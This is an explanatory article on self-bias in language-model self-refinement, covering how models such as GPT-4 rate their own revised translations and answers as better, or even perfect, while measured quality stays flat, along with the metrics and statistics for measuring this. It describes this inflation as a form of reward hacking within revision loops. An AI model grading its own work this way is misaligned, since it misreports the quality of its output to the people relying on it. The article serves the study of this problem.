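# How language models' ratings of their own work inflate over rounds of self-refinement

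## What are self-refinement and self-bias?

Self-refinement is a procedure in which one language model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it, usually several times, with no change to the model's weights. In many variants the model also grades its own work, and those grades determine which draft is kept. Self-bias is the amount by which the grades exceed the quality measured by an outside standard, such as human ratings, a reference translation or a known answer. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave the term this meaning in *Pride and Prejudice* and reported that self-bias grows over successive rounds. They tested six models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, all now several generations old.

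### A translation from Yoruba

In one of their examples, GPT-4 had to translate a sentence from Yoruba, a West African language, into English. In the reference translation, a speaker describes "4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that used to be diabetic". GPT-4 wrote a draft and revised it twice. A human rater and GPT-4 each scored all three versions on a scale where 0 is a perfect translation, a minor error subtracts one point, a major error subtracts five, and the lowest possible score is −25.

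| Version | Core of the wording | Human score | GPT-4's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 |
| First revision | "four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −12 | −10 |
| Second revision | "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | −11 | 0 |

The changes are cosmetic. "At this point" became "Currently" and then "Presently". The verb introducing the speaker's remark changed from "added" to "clarified" to "elaborated". The animals were first described as "without diabetes", then as "healthy", and finally as "non-diabetic", which means the same as the original "without diabetes".

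Three mistakes remained after both rounds. The mice are still called rats, and their age of four months is still given as a count of four animals. The most serious mistake is that healthy animals fall ill, whereas in the original, sick animals recovered.

GPT-4 and the human both gave the draft a score of −11. That score could come from two major errors and a minor one, so GPT-4 was able to find serious fault with this translation. Two rewordings later it listed no errors, and the gap between the two graders had grown from 0 points to 2 and then to 11. Xu and colleagues chose this sentence as an illustration, so it can't establish a general pattern. Their evidence for one is their averages over ten rounds.

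### How the loop works

In the translation experiments the loop ran as follows.

1. **Draft.** The model sees the source sentence and three worked examples of translation, and writes a first version.
2. **Feedback.** The same model gets a new prompt that casts it as an annotator of machine translation. It sees the source, the current translation and some worked annotations, but not the reference translation. It returns a list of errors, each with a location, a type and a severity.
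3. **Revision.** The model sees the source, the current translation and the error list, with an instruction to fix all errors and permission to rewrite a bad translation from scratch.
4. **Acceptance.** The model annotates the revision in the same way. The revision replaces the previous version only if it scores higher.
5. **Stop.** The loop ends after a number of rounds fixed in advance.

GPT-4 translated another Yoruba sentence as "He locked the WiFi door". In its feedback on its own translation, it flagged the phrase as a mistranslation, and it then revised the sentence to "He secured the WiFi connection".

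Xu and colleagues compute the self-rating by deducting points for each error the model lists, rather than by asking the model for a number. An error that the model overlooks therefore does not lower the score. A score of 0 can mean that the translation is perfect or that the model missed every error, and nothing inside the loop distinguishes the two cases.

The model also has no access to the history, since its prompt at each step contains only the latest translation or the latest feedback. When GPT-4 graded its second revision of the mouse sentence, the prompt no longer included the list of faults that had lost the draft eleven points. The same faults were still there, but GPT-4 had no earlier list to compare the revision against.

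The acceptance rule is meant to guard against bad revisions, but it works only as well as the self-ratings are accurate. It keeps revision *r* over the previous version *y* only when *s*(*r*) > *s*(*y*), where *s* is the self-rating. Both revisions of the mouse sentence passed because the self-rating rose from −11 to −10 and then to 0. The human scored the first revision below the draft and the second no higher than the draft, so a rule that used the human's scores would have kept the draft.

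Other loops have no such rule and accept every revision. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) treats this choice as a policy decision separate from the revising itself, to be judged against two simple baselines, always keeping the original answer and always taking the new one. Zhang compared policies using the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the same revision procedure on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. The model got 80.8% right at the first attempt, 72.3% when every revision was accepted, and 86.0% when a trained classifier picked in advance which answers to send for revision. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory.

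### The dispute over self-correction

In 2023, Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced the loop of drafting, feedback and revision under the name Self-Refine. They reported that it beat a single pass by 5 to 40 percentage points with models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one task, which was to write a coherent text using 20 to 30 given words, coverage of the words rose from 44% to 67%.

Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported the opposite for reasoning problems. Each model reviewed its answer and then answered again, with no outside help. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell further, from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round.

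Huang and colleagues gave two explanations for the conflict, neither of which involves inflated grades. One is that some earlier studies (not Self-Refine) had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K this way, but a loop that stops as soon as the answer is right can't replace a right answer with a wrong one, and someone who already has the answers has little need for the model.

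Huang and colleagues criticized Self-Refine for the prompts in its word-coverage task. The opening prompt did not make clear that the text had to include all the words, but the feedback prompt had the model identify any that were missing. They re-ran the task on a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. With the original prompts, self-refinement raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. With one added sentence telling the model to include every word, the first draft reached 81.8%, and refining that draft lowered coverage to 75.1%. On this task, at least, most of the benefit seems to have come from stating the task clearly.

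Xu and colleagues proposed a more general explanation, based on the fact that every self-refinement loop depends on the model's ability to evaluate text. They hypothesised that if this evaluation is biased, repeated refinement amplifies the bias, and the model ends up making corrections that raise the grade without improving the text. The loop should therefore help when a model grades itself accurately and stall when it grades itself generously, which would account for both sets of results.

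Inflated self-rating fits the mouse sentence very well, but it fits the losses that Huang and colleagues found less well. A model that overrates its answers should tend to leave them alone, yet GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions collapsed because it abandoned right answers. Huang and colleagues suggested that the wrong options there often look relevant, so a prompt to reconsider nudges the model towards a different one. They attributed the underlying problem to the model's inability to judge its own correctness, which is close to what Xu and colleagues believe. But a model that judges poorly can underrate its answers as well as overrate them. Inflated self-rating therefore explains loops that fail to improve answers better than it explains loops that make them worse.

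*Contextual Drag* (2026) offers a rival account that doesn't involve grading, in which errors from an earlier attempt remain in the prompt and make similar errors more likely in later attempts. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, lost accuracy over rounds of refinement, while a majority vote over independent attempts by the same model improved steadily.

Tests of newer models have not settled the argument. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models one chance to revise their answers without outside help. Accuracy rose most on logic puzzles in which the model must find true/false values that satisfy a formula, which are hard to solve but easy to check. DeepSeek V3.1 went from 78.6% to 92.7% on these puzzles, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one in more than 2.1% of cases. On harder question sets, that figure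 reached 13.25%. The hypothesis of Xu and colleagues predicts this sort of pattern, since a model should grade itself best where checking is easy. However, the result supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because Stav and colleagues measured accuracy and not self-ratings.

Zhang studied 29 open-weight models and found that accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which improved by 25.5 points on GSM8K, changed 19.1% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones.

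Most researchers have stopped relying on a model's unaided self-criticism. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that almost every new system ties its critique to some outside signal, such as a retrieved document or the result of running the code.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The model is biased towards its own work" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the model rates its work too high, that it rates its work above equally good work by others, or that it overrates its work more as the rounds of self-refinement go on.

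Self-bias in the strict sense is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs too high. The measure is the model's mean self-rating minus the mean quality of its outputs, as judged by an outside standard on the same scale. This doesn't require text from any other model. Not all models overrate themselves. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer when the supplied documents are defective, had several models write test cases and then check their own and each other's. GPT-4o approved 100% of the cases it had written, while its peers approved 91.9% of them. Claude-4-Sonnet approved 88.0% of its own cases, while its peers approved 96.7%. The outside standard here is the opinion of other models, which is weaker than a known answer, but the difference in direction is clear.

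Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own work above equally good work by others, so testing for it requires work by others to compare. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) defines it strictly as the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior output, compared with a similarly inferior output from another model. A model that is equally lenient with everyone's work has self-bias but no self-preference, while a model that marks everything too low can still show self-preference if it rates its own work above equally good work by others.

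Amplification is growth in this gap over rounds of refinement, so detecting it requires measuring the gap at least twice. A model that overrates every version by five points has a steady self-bias but no amplification. With the mouse sentence, by contrast, GPT-4 showed no bias on the draft, and the whole gap appeared during revision.

The literature does not reliably distinguish self-bias from self-preference. Xu and colleagues describe self-bias as a model's tendency to favour its own generation, which sounds like self-preference, but their formula compares the model with a standard, not with a competitor. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) aims to measure self-preference, but it subtracts a trusted "gold" judgment from the score a model gives its own response, which is how self-bias is calculated. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) treats self-bias in improvement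 loops as a separate subject from self-preference in judges. Separating them is safer because a widening gap between self-rating and measured quality does not by itself show that a model recognises its own text or prefers it.

A self-rating that rises while quality stays the same is also an example of reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. The term usually describes what happens when training changes a model's weights. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) applies it to revision loops, where the weights stay fixed but the model still works towards an imperfect measure of what readers want.

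## How is self-bias measured?

Xu and colleagues write self-bias, the average gap between a model's own scores and an outside standard, as a formula:

Bias = (1/*n*) · Σ (E[*s*ᵢ] − *q*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of texts, and *i* identifies one of them. The model's rating of text *i* is *s*ᵢ, and the text's true quality is *q*ᵢ (in the original notation, θ̂ᵢ and θᵢ). A language model can rate the same text differently each time, so the formula uses the expected rating E[*s*ᵢ], the average over many ratings. The Σ adds up the differences for all *n* texts. The result is positive if the model overrates its work on average and negative if it underrates it.

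The gaps on the mouse sentence were for a single text. A round's self-bias is the average of such gaps over many sentences at that round.

### What the average hides

Suppose a model underrates two translations by one point each and overrates a third by two points. The mean error is zero, but the errors are lopsided, with two small ones on one side and a large one on the other. To catch such cases, Xu and colleagues add a second statistic, distance skewness:

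dSkew = 1 − Σ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / Σ |*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ − 2γ|

Here *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the rating errors on texts *i* and *j*, meaning self-rating minus quality. Both sums run over all ordered pairs of texts, including each text paired with itself, and the vertical bars denote absolute value. γ is the point around which the measure tests for symmetry. A fair grader's errors should be symmetric around zero, so γ is 0 here and drops out.

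The top of the fraction adds up the distances between errors, and the bottom adds up the distances between each error and the negative of another, because *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ is the same as *x*ᵢ − (−*x*ⱼ). If the errors are symmetric around zero, flipping their signs gives the same set of errors, so the two totals are equal and the skewness is 0. If every error is the same positive number, the top is zero, so the skewness is 1.

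| Errors | Mean error | Top of fraction | Bottom of fraction | Distance skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| −1, −1, 2 | 0 | 12 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 0, 2, 10 | 4 | 40 | 72 | 0.44 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 54 | 1 |
| 0, −2, −10 | −4 | 40 | 72 | 0.44 |

In the second row, the errors are −1, −1 and 2. Four ordered pairs combine −1 with 2, which are 3 apart, so the numerator is 4 × 3 = 12. In the denominator, the four pairings of −1 with −1 add 2 each, the four pairings of −1 with 2 add 1 each, and the pairing of 2 with itself adds 4, for a total of 16. The skewness is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25.

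The last row shows that distance skewness has no direction, so a model that underrates itself can score as high as one that overrates itself. When Gemini translated from Javanese, for instance, its skewness fell and then rose over the rounds because it began by underrating its translations and ended by overrating them. Skewness also doesn't reflect the size of the errors. Three errors of 0.1 points each give a skewness of 1, and so do three errors of 3 points. Skewness is therefore of little use unless the bias is reported with it.

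Neither bias nor skewness measures how often the grader is wrong. If a model grades its own answers to 100 mathematics problems, approving 20 wrong answers and rejecting 20 right ones, the errors cancel and both statistics are 0, although 40 of the 100 verdicts are mistaken. If the model instead approves 30 wrong answers and rejects no right ones, both are 0.30. So on right-or-wrong tasks, skewness adds no information beyond bias when all the errors are in the same direction.

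### The outside standards

True quality can't be measured directly, so each experiment needs a proxy for it. Xu and colleagues used 100 items per language for translation and 100 for each of the other two tasks.

| Task | Self-rating | Outside standard | Possible range of self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian or Igbo | Points off for each error the model lists, from 0 down to −25 | An automatic score converted to the same scale, plus human ratings for some Yoruba sentences | −25 to 25 |
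| A text that uses about 30 given words | 1 if the model reports no missing word, otherwise 0 | 1 if a string search finds every word, otherwise 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 if the model judges its solution correct, otherwise 0 | 1 if the final answer matches the known one, otherwise 0 | −1 to 1 |

**Human scores for translation.** The translation scale comes from MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a framework in which raters mark individual errors instead of giving an overall impression. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) developed the version most later studies use in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, usually a sentence, and each major error subtracts five points, so the lowest possible score is −25. They chose the five-point penalty after testing weights from 1 to 10, because it gave the best balance between keeping the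 rankings of translation systems stable and telling the systems apart.

The score cannot go below −25, so it doesn't change when a revision of a very bad translation reduces nine major errors to six. Human raters also disagree. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of MQM raters of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, where 1 would be perfect agreement. To address this, Freitag and colleagues averaged the scores of three professional translators for each segment, whereas Xu and colleagues used a single graduate student.

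Raters may agree even less when rarer languages are involved. In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of bilingual native speakers score the same 300 translations from 0 to 100. The correlation between the two raters was 0.57 for Yoruba but only 0.31 for Igbo, and the researchers left the Igbo ratings out of their test set. The translations were from English, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well people would agree on translations into English.

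**BLEURT.** Human ratings are expensive, so for most of the translations Xu and colleagues used BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference translation and returns a score of roughly 0 to 1. As *BLEURT* (2020) describes, it is built on the language model BERT and trained on human ratings. It compares two English texts, so it doesn't need to process the Yoruba original. But its score depends on the reference, so rewording can lower a translation's score without making the translation worse, and self-refinement produces a lot of rewording.

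A BLEURT score can't be used directly in the formula because it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of points off. Xu and colleagues converted the scores by quantile mapping, which matches scores that have the same rank in two distributions. They took 28,125 translations from a 2022 competition for translation metrics, each with a BLEURT score and a human MQM score, and sorted the two sets of scores separately. To use invented figures, if a BLEURT score of 0.6 and a human score of −6 were both at the 30th percentile of their sets, 0.6 would become −6. The conversion keeps the translations in the same order but spreads their scores over the human scale.

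Weather forecasters also use quantile mapping. *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (2025) gives the example of a forecast of 4 mm of rain per hour that the mapping turns into 6 mm, because 4 mm is as rare among the forecasts as 6 mm is among the observations. The amount of rain that follows a 4 mm forecast may vary considerably from one occasion to the next, so the mapping corrects the overall distribution but leaves individual predictions as uncertain as before. *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG* (2026) notes that when predictions correlate only partly with outcomes, quantile mapping spreads them too widely and increases their typical error.

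This affects self-bias estimates most for poor translations. Suppose BLEURT and human scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. A translation with a BLEURT score two standard deviations below average gets a mapped score that is also two standard deviations below average, but human raters would on average put such translations only one standard deviation below. The mapping would therefore make poor translations look worse than they are and exaggerate the model's self-bias.

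The conversion also may not carry over to other languages. The human MQM scores used to set the scale came from the 2022 competition and covered English to German, Chinese to English and English to Russian, but none of the four languages in the self-refinement experiments. If raters would judge a translation from Igbo more harshly or more kindly than one from Chinese with the same BLEURT score, every mapped score for Igbo is wrong. The level of self-bias in translation is therefore less certain than its change over rounds, because a constant error cancels when one round is subtracted from another.

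**Word coverage.** The string search checks only whether a text contains every required word, so nonsense can pass. A text that misses one word scores 0, the same as a text that misses ten, so a revision that fixes nine of ten omissions counts as no improvement.

In one example, GPT-4 had to write a text containing 30 given words. It left out "item" and "pull", and wrote "removing" and "serving" instead of "remove" and "serve". Its feedback on the text was "all covered". That was wrong on any reading of the task, because two words were missing. Whether the other two words count is less clear, because the worked examples in the feedback prompt accept "thrown" as a use of "throw". A model that follows those examples will pass texts that an exact search rejects, and the formula counts the disagreement as self-bias. The opposite mistake also occurs, as in another example where the feedback listed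 "lawn" as missing from a text in which a bull wanders on the lawn.

**Mathematics.** Comparing final answers is the cleanest of these standards, but it gives full marks to a right answer with faulty reasoning, so a model that objects to its own bad reasoning looks too harsh. It can also reject a right answer in an unexpected format, which makes a model that accepts that answer as its own correct work look too generous.

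### Headroom

Each of these scales has a maximum score, which limits how large self-bias can be. On the translation scale the maximum is 0, so self-bias can't exceed minus the true score. A translation with a true score of −4 can be overrated by at most 4 points, and one with a true score of −20 by at most 20. The same limit applies to averages.

On a right-or-wrong task, the average self-rating can't exceed 1, so self-bias can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that approves every answer it writes has a self-bias of 0.05 if 95% of its answers are right and 0.60 if only 40% are, a difference that comes entirely from accuracy.

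This can make comparisons between models misleading. A stronger model may show less self-bias because it judges better or because its work is already closer to the top of the scale, which leaves less room to overrate it. Dividing the bias by the headroom helps to separate the two explanations. In the example above, both models score 1, meaning that each has overrated itself as much as the scale allows.

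How much a model's self-bias can grow also depends on how high its self-ratings start. After ten rounds of translation from Yoruba, GPT-3.5 rated its work at −0.03 on average and the human rater put it at −21.9, so its self-bias had almost no room left to grow. The size of the rise alone is a bad way to rank models, because one that starts near the limit can show little amplification however poor its judgment, while one with modest initial self-ratings has room for a steep rise.

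### Level and growth

A large self-bias does not necessarily harm the loop. If a model adds the same amount *c* to the true quality of everything it grades, the condition for keeping a revision, *s*(*r*) > *s*(*y*), becomes *q*(*r*) + *c* > *q*(*y*) + *c*. The *c* cancels, so the model keeps exactly the revisions that a perfect grader would keep. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same point about picking the best of several answers: a score that is too high by a constant still ranks them correctly.

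What misleads the loop is inflation that differs between versions, as it did on the mouse sentence.

The top of the scale can also make an otherwise constant inflation uneven. If a model adds 5 points to every score but can't go above 0, translations worth −4 and −1 both get a 0. The rule requires a strictly higher score, so it rejects the better translation.

A common objection to the formula, raised in *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), is that subtracting human scores from a model's scores ignores the possibility that one judge is more lenient than the other with everyone's work. A single measurement of self-bias can't rule this out, but subtracting one measurement from another removes any difference in leniency that stays constant, because it appears in both.

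For this reason, Wahi suggests reporting the two scores along with how far the gap between them has grown from its starting value. In a revision loop, that growth is the self-bias at each round minus the self-bias at round 0. The growth is not enough without both scores from each round. In each of the following invented cases, the self-rating starts at −10, the measured quality starts at −12, and the self-bias grows from 2 points to 7.

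| What happened | Final self-rating | Final measured quality |
|---|---|---|
| The text stayed as good as it was | −5 | −12 |
| The text got worse | −9 | −16 |
| The text improved | −1 | −8 |

The same 5-point growth in self-bias could come from a loop that leaves quality unchanged, one that lowers it, or one that improves it by less than the model's ratings rise. Readers also can't compare this figure with growth on the mathematics task, where the whole scale is only one point long.

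### When there is no known answer

All of this assumes an outside standard, and for many tasks nobody has one. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, use other models instead. (Wenda Xu is the first author of both studies.) Each model ranks the outputs of every model in the group, itself included, and the measure is

Bias of model *M* = rank that *M* gives itself − average rank that the other models give *M*

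Rank 1 is the best, so a negative number means a model ranks itself higher than its peers rank it. The 2024 formula has the opposite sign.

One study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, all from 2025, on translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. In the main experiment, each model wrote 200 source texts per language, and all three models translated them. The model that had written the texts then graded the translations from 1 to 6, and the study converted these grades into ranks.

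| Translator | Rank from Gemini | Rank from GPT-4.1 | Rank from Claude | Self-rank minus peers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Each model ranked itself first. Part of the advantage came from writing the test, since a model may produce source texts that it finds easy to translate. A separate experiment used source texts written by humans, so the models only translated and graded, which is the closest match to self-rating in a revision loop. The figures there were −0.302 for Gemini, −0.443 for GPT-4.1 and −0.303 for Claude, so the models ranked themselves favourably even when they had not written the test.

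The study deliberately used rare languages because scores for Chinese-to-English translation were all close to the maximum. Gemini gave all three translators between 5.998 and 6.000 out of 6. Each model still gave itself the highest score, but the differences were tiny.

Ranks don't need a common scale, but they lose information. If three models all overrate every translation by five points, the ranks don't change and the measure is zero. The measure is therefore closer to one of self-preference than of self-bias in the strict sense.

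Another problem is that the peers have biases too. In a hypothetical case with three equally good translators, model A fairly ranks all three joint first, while B and C each rank themselves first and the other two joint second. A gives itself rank 1 and gets rank 2 from both peers, so its measured bias is −1. B and C each give themselves rank 1 and get 1 from A and 2 from the other, so their measured bias is −0.5. The only fair judge therefore appears the most biased. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their measure captures relative self-preference, with no claim to absolute truth. With only two peers for each model, one biased peer counts for half of the consensus.

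### Designing the measurement

Whatever the standard, tracking self-bias over rounds requires the same items in every round. Gemini refused to process 7 of the 100 Yoruba sentences, which it classified as sensitive. If such sentences are missing from only some rounds, the averages can change even though no translation has changed. An item that the model fails to process in even one round should be excluded from all of them, but an item whose revisions all fail the acceptance rule should stay in with its last accepted version.

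The outside grader should not know which round a text comes from, because a grader who knows that a text is the tenth revision may expect it to be good. Freitag and colleagues hid the names of the translation systems and showed the documents to each rater in a different random order. A comparison of rounds should likewise hide the round numbers and shuffle all the versions together.

Models need this protection too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt said that the text was a revision and gave a fake earlier score, drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower grades. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. On one model and one task, the researchers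 also tried asking for step-by-step reasoning and warning the model to disregard the information, but neither reduced the effect. Leaving earlier scores out of the prompt is safer.

The acceptance rule keeps a revision because the model rated it highly, and part of that high rating may be luck. If so, the rating is higher than the average the model would give the same revision over many ratings. Having the model rate the accepted revisions again gives a closer estimate of the expected rating in the formula.

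The analysis should subtract each item's rating error at round 0 from its error at the later round, then average the differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends such paired differences whenever two sets of scores cover the same questions. Hard items tend to be hard in both rounds, and pairing removes that shared variation. The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary between samples of items, is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of items. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

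If the changes in rating error across 50 sentences have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error is 8/√50, or about 1.13, and the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.2 points. Measured growth of 2 points could then be due to chance, but chance would be very unlikely to produce growth of 6 points. If the errors in each round also have a standard deviation of 8 points and correlate at 0.5 between rounds, treating the rounds as two separate samples, instead of pairing them by sentence, would widen the interval to about ±3.1 points.

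Extra rounds of refinement can't replace extra sentences. Ten versions of 50 sentences make 500 scores, but versions of the same sentence resemble each other, so a formula that treats the scores as independent will give too narrow a confidence interval. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error. Such mistakes appear to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

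That paper also runs its whole procedure on a case where nothing has changed, a check that would suit revision loops. One could grade the same drafts twice and label the second set of grades as a later round. Any growth in self-bias would then have to come from the measurement itself. The confidence interval can't reveal such a fault because it covers only the uncertainty from sampling sentences. That uncertainty shrinks slowly as the sample grows. With the same standard deviation of 8, narrowing the interval from ±2.2 points to ±1 would take about 246 sentences instead of 50.

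## Does the gap widen with each round?

Under the acceptance rule, the average self-rating of the kept texts can rise or stay the same, but it can hardly fall. When it rises, self-bias grows unless measured quality rises at least as fast. The rule has a similar effect in newer systems that score each change on a fixed set of tasks. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that final scores exceeded accuracy on fresh tasks by 13 to 20 points when a loop reused the same 16 tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256 tasks.

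In *Perils of Self-Feedback*, the preprint of *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tracked whether quality kept up with the ratings over as many as ten rounds. They tested three proprietary models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro) and three families of open-weight models (Llama 2, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE). The translation results cover all six, but the results for word coverage and mathematics cover only the three proprietary models.

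### Translation from four languages

The sentences came from Flores-200, a collection of the same texts in about 200 languages. Xu and colleagues picked Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo because GPT-4 already translated languages such as Chinese almost as well as people do, leaving little for refinement to improve.

Averaged over the four languages, every model overrated its translations, and every model's self-bias grew over the rounds. Only the largest Llama 2 model levelled off, after about five rounds. Self-bias was higher for GPT-3.5 and the open-weight models than for GPT-4 and Gemini. In Xu and colleagues' plots for GPT-4 and Gemini, the self-ratings kept rising over the ten rounds while the BLEURT scores did not improve.

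The mouse sentence is an example of how bad a translation can be and still pass. In another run, a model's last version was about "four sugar-free sodas that are very low in calories". The model found no errors in it, but the human rater found three major ones.

Formatting errors can't explain why the ratings grow by several points. If a model stopped following the expected format, the errors it listed might go uncounted, which would raise its ratings. Xu and colleagues therefore had 1,200 pieces of feedback checked by hand, 100 for each model at round 1 and another 100 at round 5. Between 93% and 100% of each model's feedback had the right format, and no model's share changed by more than one percentage point between the two rounds. A change of one percentage point can move an average on this scale by at most 0.25 points.

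Gemini's self-bias on Javanese, by contrast, started negative and later became positive. In a made-up example, if quality stays at −8 while the self-rating rises from −11 to −8 to −4, self-bias goes from −3 to 0 to 4. At the middle step, the model appears to rate itself accurately, but only because its rising ratings happen to match the actual quality at that point.

Gemini's early underrating of its own output is also less certain than the later rise in its bias, because a constant error in the converted BLEURT scores would change when the bias crosses zero but not how much it rises.

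### The human check on Yoruba

To check the automatic scores, Xu and colleagues had one graduate student mark the errors in 50 Yoruba sentences for each proprietary model at round 0 and again at round 10. The last column below is self-bias divided by headroom, the largest self-bias possible given the human score.

| Model | Round | Human score | Self-rating | Self-bias | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
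| GPT-4 | 0 | −15.0 | −6.92 | 8.06 | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | −15.1 | −0.52 | 14.6 | 97% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | −22.2 | −2.61 | 19.6 | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10 | −21.9 | −0.03 | 21.9 | over 99% |
| Gemini | 0 | −17.3 | −8.92 | 9.62 | 48–56% |
| Gemini | 10 | −18.3 | −0.72 | 17.6 | 96% |

The human scores barely changed over ten rounds. They fell slightly for GPT-4's and Gemini's translations and rose slightly for GPT-3.5's, so nearly all of the growth in self-bias came from rising self-ratings.

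The figures for Gemini at round 0 are inconsistent. A human score of −17.3 and a self-rating of −8.92 imply a self-bias of about 8.4, but the paper reports 9.62, so the table gives a range for the share of headroom. This difference has little effect on the result, because Gemini's self-bias roughly doubles from either starting point. The paper also gives two values for Gemini's distance skewness at that round, 0.455 in the main text and 0.355 in the appendix.

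Xu and colleagues call the increases significant but report no confidence intervals. With 50 sentences, a 95% interval around GPT-4's increase of 6.5 points would include zero only if the changes in rating error had a standard deviation of more than 23 points, which is hardly possible on a scale that spans 25 points. Gemini's increase is larger still. GPT-3.5's increase of 2.3 points is less certain, because a standard deviation of a little over 8 points would be enough for the interval to include zero.

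Relative to the room available, GPT-3.5 inflated its ratings the most, so its small increase doesn't show that it resists amplification. Its self-rating started at −2.61, so it could rise by at most 2.61 points, and it rose by 2.58. GPT-4's rating rose by 6.40 of a possible 6.92 points, and Gemini's rose by 8.20 of a possible 8.92.

By round 10, all three models gave almost every translation a perfect score, which put their self-bias within 5% of the maximum. After that, the gap can hardly widen unless the translations get worse. Because the models grade almost identically by then, the differences in their self-bias come from the quality of their translations. GPT-3.5 had the worst translations and the highest self-bias, followed by Gemini and then GPT-4.

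The scale's minimum of −25 can also hide real improvements when first drafts score close to it, as most of GPT-3.5's did. They averaged −22.2, so fewer than one in five can have scored −10 or better. The finding of no improvement is therefore weak for GPT-3.5. It is stronger for GPT-4, whose average of −15 left more room for a better translation to register.

### Better English, same mistakes

Xu and colleagues also scored the Yoruba translations with UniEval, a trained metric that rates separate qualities of a text, and found that fluency and understandability rose consistently over the ten rounds of revision for all three models. Neither quality requires the translation to be correct, and the mistranslated sentence about sugar-free sodas is still clear English.

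Because of this, the old objection that reference-based metrics undervalue good rewordings matters more. If the revisions were improving in ways that BLEURT can't measure, the rise in self-ratings would be justified and part of the self-bias would be an artefact.

There is good evidence that such metrics can mislead. In *Iterative Translation Refinement with Large Language Models*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 revise translations up to four times, mostly between major languages. The model did not rate its own work, and there was no rule for accepting or rejecting revisions. They scored the results with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference, and with COMET, a trained metric more like BLEURT. From German to English, BLEU fell from 30.9 to 23.1, while the reference-based version of COMET barely moved, from 0.861 to 0.853. When GPT-3.5 revised translations by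 other systems, BLEU fell by up to about a third.

Native speakers still preferred the revised version to the first draft for fluency in all four translation directions tested, comparing 50 pairs in each. Bilingual raters who also saw the source preferred the revision for overall quality in translations between English and Chinese. On this evidence, a falling BLEU score indicates very little about quality, and a trained metric's score can stay flat even when style improves.

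However, the human comparisons used only the first revision, so they don't show whether the fourth or tenth is better. A version of COMET that needs no reference gave later rounds higher scores in many cases, but Chen and colleagues used that same metric to pick the best round to report, which inflates that round's score. GPT-3.5 also had much better drafts to work on than it produced from Yoruba, and polishing the wording improves a draft that already has the right meaning.

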